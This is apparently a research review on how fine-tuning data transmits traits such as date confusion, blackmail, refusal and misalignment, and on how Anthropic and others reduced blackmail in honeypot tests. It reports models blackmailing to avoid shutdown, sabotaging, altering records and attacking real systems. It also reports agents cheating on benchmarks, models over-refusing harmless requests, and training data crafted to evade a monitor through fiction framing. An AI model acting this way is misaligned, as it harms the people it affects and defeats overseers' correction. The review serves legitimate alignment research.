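On the real SFT data, removing the 10% of demonstrations ranked as most responsible for a behaviour generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% did not help much more. The most surprising case is telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 50 of the 25,000 demonstrations (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 that a method ranked as most responsible did not make the model say it any less.

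The training run in which the probe seemed to succeed with ethical frameworks had barely turned the model into an assistant. The model scored like the mid-trained checkpoint on the other six behaviours too. For the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers removed increasing amounts of data, either in the order of the judge's ranking or at random. The behaviour declined at about the same rate both ways, as expected if it depended on the amount of SFT and not on particular examples.

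Refusal was the exception, and it clearly fell when the researchers removed the examples chosen by the probe or the judge. They also trained a model only on coding problems, and it refused no more often than before SFT. When they added the quarter of the data that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, the refusals appeared.

### Behaviours that come back from coding problems

The coding-only model also showed the other six behaviours, although bold text and validating feelings were weaker than after the full mixture. Training only on reasoning and science problems gave similar results. Coding problems rarely involve an upset user or a political question, so the model probably did not learn these behaviours from them directly.

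The researchers' best guess is that mid-training had already taught the model to play various assistants, and that SFT mostly makes it play one of them more consistently. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes the Tülu 3 demonstrations, which the institute later used to build part of the SFT set. If the behaviours are part of the assistant character, any data that brings out the character will also bring out the behaviours.

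Two further tests support this. When the researchers began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", its scores moved towards those of the SFT model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A sizeable gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three behaviours that were weak after coding-only training. The researchers also cut off Olmo 3 Think's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The mid-trained model went on to show most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings, so SFT seems to have taught those two.

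This explanation is incomplete. If SFT taught the model to validate feelings, filtering should have worked on that behaviour as it did on refusal, but it did not. Filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint before mid-training, particularly for validating feelings, so part of the problem may be that the model had already learned these behaviours during mid-training. The researchers had to train the earlier checkpoint four times as long to get a coherent assistant.

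The result for bold text is disputed. The researchers deleted the double asterisks that mark bold text from their training data, and the share of answers containing bold text did not fall. A reader objected that this edit had covered only coding data, and reported that removing bold from the right data did reduce it in a quick replication done with Claude's help. The mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of answers in the replication, compared with 29% in the original experiment, which would leave much less bold for SFT to add. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, and the two sets of test questions may have differed. Until this is resolved, the bold-text result is weak support for the claim that filtering fails.

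The experiment's small scale is another reason for caution. A small adapter trained on 1% of the data may mostly bring out what the mid-trained model can already do. Full SFT changes the model much more, so it may teach more behaviours that a filter could remove.

### Gemini after SFT alone

Google DeepMind's experiments are closer to real development because they used the company's own models and SFT data. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, its interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also been through RL and the rest of post-training.

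The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals of harmless requests, answers to harmful ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers, and had LLM judges look for unwanted behaviour. The SFT-only models and the production models scored similarly across these tests, which the team had not expected.

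The comparison shows that the later stages changed little on these measures. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because the team published no scores for the pretrained models alone. One reader suggested that Google's safety RL might be ineffective, or that the tests might miss what RL changes. Google DeepMind does not claim that the result holds for other model families. It doesn't fully hold for the Olmo models, because DPO made them more compliant with harmful requests and more likely to give up correct answers. For Gemini, though, the SFT data is the natural place to look for the source of a bad trait.

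### Swapping the teacher's answers

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), the team looked at three traits that Gemini had after SFT:

- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that it is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise 800 documents dated from that year.
- Blackmail, in a contrived test where the model works as an email assistant and could use compromising information as leverage.
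- Negative emotion, in which the model expresses distress when the user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

Filtering had already failed to remove negative emotion from Gemini, and deleting data removes prompts and answers together. The team therefore kept the prompts fixed and changed the teacher model that wrote the answers. It took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four training sets. One kept Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The student model was always the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash.

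Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when Olmo's teachers had. The runs with Kimi and GLM fitted the same pattern, as students tended to show more of a trait when their teachers did. Since only the answers differed, they must account for most of the difference in behaviour. However, the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they did not simply copy them.

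The team then swapped the answers to small groups of prompts. For date confusion, it chose the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it chose the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. This table shows how each swap affected the trait it targeted.

| The chosen 5% to 7% of prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
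| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Still present |

A small part of the data was thus enough to produce the trait, and replacing the answers in that part was enough to prevent it. Deleting the same prompts and answers had almost no effect, so a developer who only tried deletion might well wrongly conclude that those examples had nothing to do with the trait.

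The team found these groups by guessing. Of the five kinds of prompt it tried, only those that mention dates affected date confusion more than a random swap of the same size would. Nearly all five kinds affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's answers to 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, increased blackmail even though they made up less than 1% of the training set. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, which would explain why many kinds of example can transmit the behaviour. These results are preliminary, and the blackmail scores were noisy.

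The published Olmo 3 almost never blackmails, but this is weak evidence about its character because it hardly ever notices the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers is a better comparison, because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students. It was also the least likely of them to blackmail when it did notice.

Swapping requires a teacher that does not have the trait. With such a teacher, the transfer can also help the developer. The team points out that once a teacher has learned a good behaviour, perhaps through RL, passing it on by SFT should be fairly easy. Anthropic also used new examples, rather than deletion, to stop Claude from blackmailing.

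### Owls in lists of numbers

Filtering may have failed because the traits travel through patterns that no reader could notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that this can happen. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A strict filter kept only responses in the right format, so the data never mentioned owls. When they fine-tuned the original model on these lists, without the instruction, it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Training on lists that the same model wrote without the instruction did not have this effect.

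The same method transmitted preferences for other animals and for trees. It also transmitted misalignment from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, the teacher wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the student became misaligned even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Neither LLM judges nor the researchers could reliably detect the traits when they read the data.

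Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this. It is easiest to follow for a student trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the student's parameters are $\theta_0$ and the teacher's are $\theta_0+d$, where $d$ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about $Jd$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each parameter. One training step moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and

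$$d\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}Jd\big)=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. For example, in a model with two parameters and one output, with $d=(1,2)$, $J=(3,-1)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the outputs differ by 3 − 2 = 1, so the step is (0.3, −0.1). The second parameter moves away from the teacher's value, but the student's overall distance from the teacher still falls from 2.24 to 2.21.

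The argument applies only when the student and teacher start from the same parameters. Otherwise, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and training the student to match the teacher's outputs doesn't necessarily transfer the trait. The experimental results are consistent with this. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano transmitted a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5. Transmission also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

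Within a model family, the effect can be large. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's tendency to refuse and trained students on its answers to harmless questions. They measured loss of safety by how often the models complied with harmful requests. Llama 2 students took on 25% to 32% of the teacher's loss once the damage to the teacher was severe, and Qwen2.5 students took on up to 61%. Some of this may not be strictly subliminal, because a teacher that can't refuse may also answer harmless questions noticeably more compliantly.

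### What could fill the gap after filtering

Subliminal learning of this kind doesn't explain the Gemini results, because date confusion and blackmail passed from one Gemini model to the other even though the two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, started from different parameters. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, 2026) found that a habit of rationalising also passed from a Qwen teacher to Gemma and Llama students. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so a filter for broken rules would have removed nothing.

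Pretraining might instead determine how the model behaves in situations the SFT data doesn't cover. If no demonstration shows how to react to a document from 2026, the model may fall back on its pretraining text, most of which is older. This can't be the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, because both largely disappeared when the team changed only the answers. It could still explain negative emotion, which fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's but depended little on who wrote the answers. It also resembles the best guess for Olmo 3, which is that mid-training had already supplied most of the behaviours.

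A more ordinary explanation is that the filter misses mild traces of the trait. An answer that calls a 2026 document "supposedly recent" might pass a judge looking for open disbelief, and a few hundred such answers could still teach a model to doubt the date. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, as expected if each answer contributed a little. This explanation is less convincing for Olmo 3, where coding problems alone produced political leanings.

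The last explanation is that training selects a whole persona. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and SFT makes it more likely to imitate some of them. If Gemini's answers as a whole fit an assistant that doubts dates, the student will tend to act like that assistant, even if none of the remaining answers mentions a date.

Research on emergent misalignment provides direct evidence that models represent such personas. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after harmful training. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they found "misaligned persona" features that predict emergent misalignment and can cause or suppress it. Owain Evans, who co-wrote *Subliminal Learning*, told 80,000 Hours that some models even wrote that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment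 Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) asked why a model trained on one kind of bad advice doesn't learn to give only that kind. They found that general misalignment fits the training data better than narrow misalignment and is more robust. To get a model that was misaligned in only one area, they had to add a penalty for drift.

A hypothetical calculation shows how a persona could survive when examples are deleted but not when they are replaced. Suppose two assistants are equally likely before SFT, one that doubts it is 2026 and one that doesn't. The doubter is 1.01 times as likely as the other assistant to give each of Gemini's 734 answers that mention a date, and 1.001 times as likely to give each of the other 9,266. The other assistant is 1.02 times as likely as the doubter to give each replacement answer on dates.

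| Answers to the date prompts | Odds that the student becomes the doubter |
|---|---|
| Gemini's | 16 million to 1 |
| Dropped | 10,500 to 1 |
| Swapped for the other teacher's | 1 to 195 |

Deleting examples removes the strongest evidence for the doubter, but the weak evidence in thousands of ordinary answers is still enough to decide the outcome. Each ordinary answer favours the doubter by a tenth of one per cent, which is too little for any filter to detect, but any 5,000 of them together favour the doubter by 148 to 1. Coding data alone was similarly enough for Olmo 3. Swapping examples, unlike deleting them, adds evidence for the other side.

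The same arithmetic would apply without any persona if each ordinary answer contained a faint trace of doubt. The Gemini experiments can't separate these two explanations, and the team says it doesn't know which is right. But the three traits responded differently to the same changes of teacher and prompt, which is evidence against the simplest persona explanation, in which one underlying "Gemini-ness" produces all the model's habits.

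These results help to explain why attribution methods often disappoint on SFT data. The methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. When any large enough part of the data can produce a behaviour, that effect is close to zero for nearly every example.

Traits do not always pass from teacher to student. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the AI company CTGT, used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored model, as the teacher. Students trained on its answers about finance were no more censored than the original American model. CTGT sells models for finance, so it has an interest in this result. But *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, cites experiments by Arthur Conmy in which political censorship did transfer, even after he filtered out the examples that plainly showed it. The subject of the training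 prompts may explain the difference, since finance questions offer few occasions for political evasion.

### Data that passes inspection

Nobody was trying to hide anything in these cases. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested a deliberate attempt to do so. Claude wrote training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but still made a small research model misaligned. It did this mostly by presenting the behaviour as fiction or roleplay. Claude had unlimited practice against the monitor, which a real attacker might not have.

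Even a perfect judge of single examples could miss a problem that arises only when examples are combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) built on the number lists from the subliminal learning experiments. The researchers told the teacher to answer in German and included the same user name in every prompt. A student trained on a modest number of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists, written without the German instruction and for users with other names, the student answered in German to most messages containing the original name and to no others.

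Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data, which would normally dilute a bad influence, resolved an ambiguity here. In the original set, the task and the name always appeared together, so the model could link the change in the teacher's answers to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists showed the same task without the change, which left the name as the only explanation. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary answers also tied the goblin habit more closely to its training prompt.

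Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with misalignment. Their bad examples showed a model gaming the criteria for a task under an inoculation prompt that instructed it to do so. Training on these examples alone hardly changed the student's behaviour elsewhere. Training on them mixed with ordinary answers to similar tasks made the student more than twice as likely to give misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt, but did not change its behaviour under a normal prompt. A developer who tested the bad examples alone, or tested the final model only under normal prompts, would have seen almost nothing wrong.

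These experiments used purpose-made data, two small models and a tiny image classifier. But pipelines that combine answers from several specialised teachers could produce the same conditions by accident. If only the coding teacher has a bad habit, the other teachers' answers serve as the clean data, and the student may learn to show the habit only when it writes code. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify each answer's source before mixing the data, though they have not tested whether this helps.

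## Choosing new examples to stop blackmail by Claude

When Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests, it concluded that the main problem was missing training data. Filtering can remove examples that taught an unwanted behaviour but can't supply missing ones, so Anthropic added new examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes these examples and compares how well they worked.

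### The tests

In the best-known test, the model is an agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. It learns that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model with the approval of the company's leaders. It can accept the decision or threaten to expose the affair. In one version, the system prompt gives the model the goal of serving American interests, and a model that chose blackmail reasoned that it could not serve them after being shut down. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Models from other developers also chose blackmail.

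Anthropic calls such a test a honeypot, because it offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Two other honeypots tempt the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Many of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the scenarios, so the model could not have learned about them in pretraining.

### Three possible causes

The researchers considered three explanations:

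1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as RL on coding tasks.
3. The safety training had a gap, and in situations it did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could use email. They think Claude took the test prompt to be the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

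In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to the Claude character, which fits the persona explanation for Gemini's habits.

Anthropic also ran a small version of its post-training, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen, so this is fairly direct evidence against the first explanation. It provides little evidence about the second, because the run left out most of the coding and other skills training. The second explanation is plausible, since *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which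 models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL went on to sabotage safety research.

Kutasov and colleagues also note that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour without any change to the rest of training. This shows that the gap could be filled, but it doesn't prove that the gap caused the misbehaviour, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

### Declining the bait, with and without reasons

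The researchers first tried training on situations close to the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of new honeypots and responded to them, and an LLM judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. SFT on these reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, although every transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the tests.

Selecting transcripts by their scores from the RLHF preference model worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model, like Claude, was bad at judging how an agent should behave in these scenarios.

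Next, they changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt during sampling and removing it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The judge again kept only responses in which Claude resisted the temptation to misbehave.

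| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining the bait, written under the ethical instruction | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The figures are averages over the three honeypots. The second and third rows used nearly the same amount of data, so the amount can't explain the difference between them. The results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts.

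They conclude that the reasons in a demonstration matter more than the action. In one sample response, written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It discusses its goals and the rival's safety record at length, then says briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In another, written with the instruction, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data. It lists its ethical obligations, then plans to document the problem and object through proper channels.

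The second response gives better reasons and also gives the model something constructive to do. Because the experiment changed both at once, it is stronger evidence that better-written responses help in general than that better reasons help in particular. These reasons are in the visible response, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking stage for all these datasets.

Misalignment fell further when the training prompts kept an instruction telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but the responses were well behaved. This is inoculation prompting in reverse. The model presumably had to learn more because it had to behave well despite the prompt.

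### Training on advice instead

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative, because a low score may then mean only that the model has learned to recognise this kind of trap. Anthropic saw this happen with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that it trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the honeypots.

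The researchers therefore looked for training data that was unlike the tests. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma of whether to break a norm or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools or goal of its own, and nothing threatens its existence.

In a published example, a security engineer at a power company asks for help with ransomware attacks. Staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The attacks now move faster than the approvals, and the engineer asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because it doesn't know the grid and thinks a wider group should decide. It suggests finding out why the earlier response failed, allowing automatic actions that are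 easy to reverse, and speeding up the approvals.

The recipe for such examples has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Sample a response, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude review the whole transcript next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

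Step 4 mostly makes the prompts more realistic. Claude is told that too many users introduce themselves by name or write long, well-organised messages, and that too many system prompts describe the model as having abilities it can see it lacks. Misalignment was about 2% without this step and 1% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

Leaving out step 6 raised the rate to 19%, barely below the 22% of the untrained model. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the second draft. Without it, dilemmas on the right subject did little, even when Claude answered them under an instruction to follow the constitution. The rewrite can change the reasoning, the tone and the advice, and no version changed only one of these, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

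Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote this data and was trained on it, so the improvement didn't come from a more capable teacher. When given the constitution and a chance to revise, the model could already write better responses than it normally gave, and training made those better responses its default. This resembles rejection sampling, except that the model edits its answers instead of choosing among them.

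The 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as the 85 million tokens of honeypots. The advice data also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. The second result matters more, because the larger honeypot set had already brought the honeypot score down to about 1%.

After this training, the model reasoned quite differently in the blackmail test. It considered five options, including blackmail and raising concerns with management, and decided to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had properly approved it.

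### Documents and stories

If the model had reverted to what it learned in pretraining, changing what it learned there should also help. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model to predict every token of model-written documents, as in pretraining. The researchers applied SDF to a pretrained model, then trained it on a small set of ordinary chats to make it an assistant.

To produce varied documents about the constitution, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divided these into several thousand subtypes, including a French podcast sceptical about AI progress, and drafted several documents for each. A new instance of Claude then rewrote every draft, and the results were scored and the weak ones discarded. Claude was instructed to include critical and neutral documents as well as positive ones, and not to invent facts about the outside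 world, because the model being trained might have learned them as true.

Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best mixture, which put more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered it from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 1% from the advice data, because they measure blackmail alone and the starting model had received only a little chat training.

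In one set of about 12,000 stories, the narration described the AI character's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding this set reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues say that the stories did not target blackmail and that many were about ordinary difficult conversations, although The Next Web (2026) reported that the fictional AIs faced the same kinds of scenario as in the tests. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

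They also compared each set of documents with a chat version, in which Claude wrote a user question for each document and the answer was the document, lightly reworded. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. Their advantage on open-ended questions about values was small.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model usually learns facts from documents, while chats mostly teach it how an assistant behaves. If the assistant in a chat states facts about the constitution that are new to the model, the model may learn those facts, but it may also learn that the assistant makes things up. Schulman makes a similar argument about demonstrations that contain unfamiliar facts. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they say they don't fully understand the result.

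The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that the training did more than teach them to recite it. However, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Unused tools and the effect of RL

The original safety data lacked tools, so for RL the researchers also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. They kept the users' messages, most of which were harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The tasks never required the tools, but the model still improved faster on the honeypots than when it was trained on plain chats.

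The size of this effect is unclear. Kutasov and colleagues call it substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they report the experiment. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either change could have caused the effect.

To test whether the gains from SDF and SFT would last through RL, researchers prepared four versions of a small model. One had only generic SFT. The other three had SDF on the constitution, and then each had a different kind of SFT, which was either generic, on harmlessness, or on questions about Claude's values. All four then went through RL, and the versions that were better aligned before it were still better aligned afterward.

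This was a favourable test, because the RL environments targeted harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. It doesn't show what would happen if the rewards favoured bad behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

### What a score of zero means

Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and every Claude model since have scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was the other released model trained on synthetic honeypots, so its score is weak evidence of good behaviour in general. The later models' scores are better evidence, but the scenarios have been public since 2025.

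*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) includes a small replication of the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios with two Claude models, an OpenAI model and an xAI model. None took the harmful action. The researchers think that developers' training now covers these scenarios, and that a real test would need harder, less public ones. With only three attempts per condition, the results are compatible with a true rate of harmful action as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Still, if other companies' models also score zero, Claude's score is only weak evidence that Anthropic's method works.

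In a follow-up that used simulated workplaces, Anthropic describes other problems. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting as a proxy. Problems have also occurred outside simulations, including an incident in which a Claude model attacked real computer systems after arguing to itself that they were simulated. Anthropic says its tests can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

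### Tests by other researchers

The closest replication is Lowet and Kurzeja's *Constitutional adapters* (2026). They had first trained small open models on examples of blocked and successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), but the results carried over poorly to new jailbreaks. They then adapted Anthropic's recipe and had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution. For comparison, they made a second set in nearly the same way from a handbook with no ethical content, about working carefully.

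They trained a small add-on for the model on each set and subtracted the second from the first to remove the effects of format and style. In a test where an agent could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, the resulting add-on almost eliminated leaking. The add-on trained only on the constitution also worked well. The handbook data made models easier to jailbreak, so careful writing alone doesn't explain the benefit. Anthropic's own experiments had no control like the handbook data.

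The combined add-ons made the model refuse harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often and perform worse on coding and tool use. The main results are for a model with 4 billion parameters. The replication is only partly independent, because Lowet worked in an Anthropic fellowship programme and Claude wrote the data.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested more directly whether reasons matter in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, using synthetic documents, SFT and RL. One constitution gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The reasons made little difference. On tests like Anthropic's, two of the three models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did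 so about as often.

This is evidence against the idea that adding any reason to a rule will help, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's demonstrations. "Avoid harm, because America's lead in AI depends on trust" is an odd reason to be good, and the SFT responses for all three models came from a model told to consider its constitution as it reasoned. This training was also run only once per constitution.

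The researchers then used RL to reward the models for breaking the rules. In one test, they rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded the models for answering them. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, compared with 60% for the models trained on a constitution. By 120 steps the rates were about the same. The models trained on a constitution had also learned to reason that the rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. They did this in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model after the same RL. Some of the effect of the constitution training survived RL that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. Afterwards, the models with that training still cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks.

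Two studies with no apparent link to Anthropic cast more doubt on training on documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that choose well, one on the same amount about AIs that choose badly, and one on neither. All three then received reasoning training without any safety data. On realistic tests of agents, they were indistinguishable on average.

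Blackmail was one of the few tests where the documents clearly helped. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, but the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained without the documents. Part of the benefit may therefore come from training on any text about AI ethics, however the AI in it behaves. Neither Anthropic's comparison nor the careful-work handbook can separate this effect from the effect of showing good behavior, because neither included documents about badly behaved AIs.

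Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few contrary demonstrations can cancel the effect of training on documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that put profit first cut this to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter, so a model that can recall a document and says it agrees with it will not reliably act on it.

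The documents also did less for rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. When all the demonstrations followed the charter, the model obeyed such rules 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. This is a real gain, but 53% is well short of what a developer would need for situations that nobody can demonstrate in advance. In a separate test on Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the documents had a much weaker effect when RL replaced SFT. These results fit Anthropic's advice to combine documents with good demonstrations, and make the quality of the demonstrations look more important.

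### Data methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods themselves. Most ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents couldn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that a method closed. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, and also helped on a test the agents had never seen.

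The results support Anthropic's warning about training towards a single test. When agents optimised only one prompt injection test, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. It did about as well on one of three other tests of the same problem, but had almost no effect on the second and slightly worsened the result on the third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different test, and on average the winners did no better than the untrained model on the tests they hadn't seen. Some agents also trained on near-copies of the test. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and ten of those used training data that imitated a test's format.

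The evidence also supports small, carefully built datasets. The median dataset had about 300 to 2,800 examples, depending on the problem, and for most problems the better methods did not use more data. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own responses, as Anthropic's advice recipe did.

More than half used matched pairs, which are examples that differ only in the feature that should change the response. The best method against deception had the model continue pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to correct the false statement and carry on normally from the true one. This method closed 82% of the gap, and it teaches when a behaviour is appropriate without explaining why. Chen and colleagues didn't compare demonstrations with and without reasons, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts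 Anthropic's claim about them.

On sycophancy, however, the choice of data mattered much less than the training objective.

| What the agents could change | Best share of the sycophancy gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary SFT | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary SFT | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, with SFT and a penalty for drift or inconsistency | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

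These results come from one small model with one run per row, and the agents couldn't bring in better answers from a stronger model. Anthropic didn't need a stronger model for its advice data, but Claude Sonnet 4 could probably revise its own answers far better than a 2-billion-parameter model could. Rewriting may work only for a model that can already recognise a good response.

The most relevant experiment for production models used an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety-related SFT but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 could change only the data. In 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it built a set of about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. This set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this approach roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training.

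That comparison favors the small dataset because Sonnet 5 chose the dataset's examples to do well on the same automated audit that produced the 65%, while production training has many other aims. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive RL on other tasks.

The agents' work also shows how easily a method can raise a safety score while making the model less useful. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best accepted method closed 21.6% of the gap across ten problems. Another method closed 48.0%, but it failed the researchers' checks because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.
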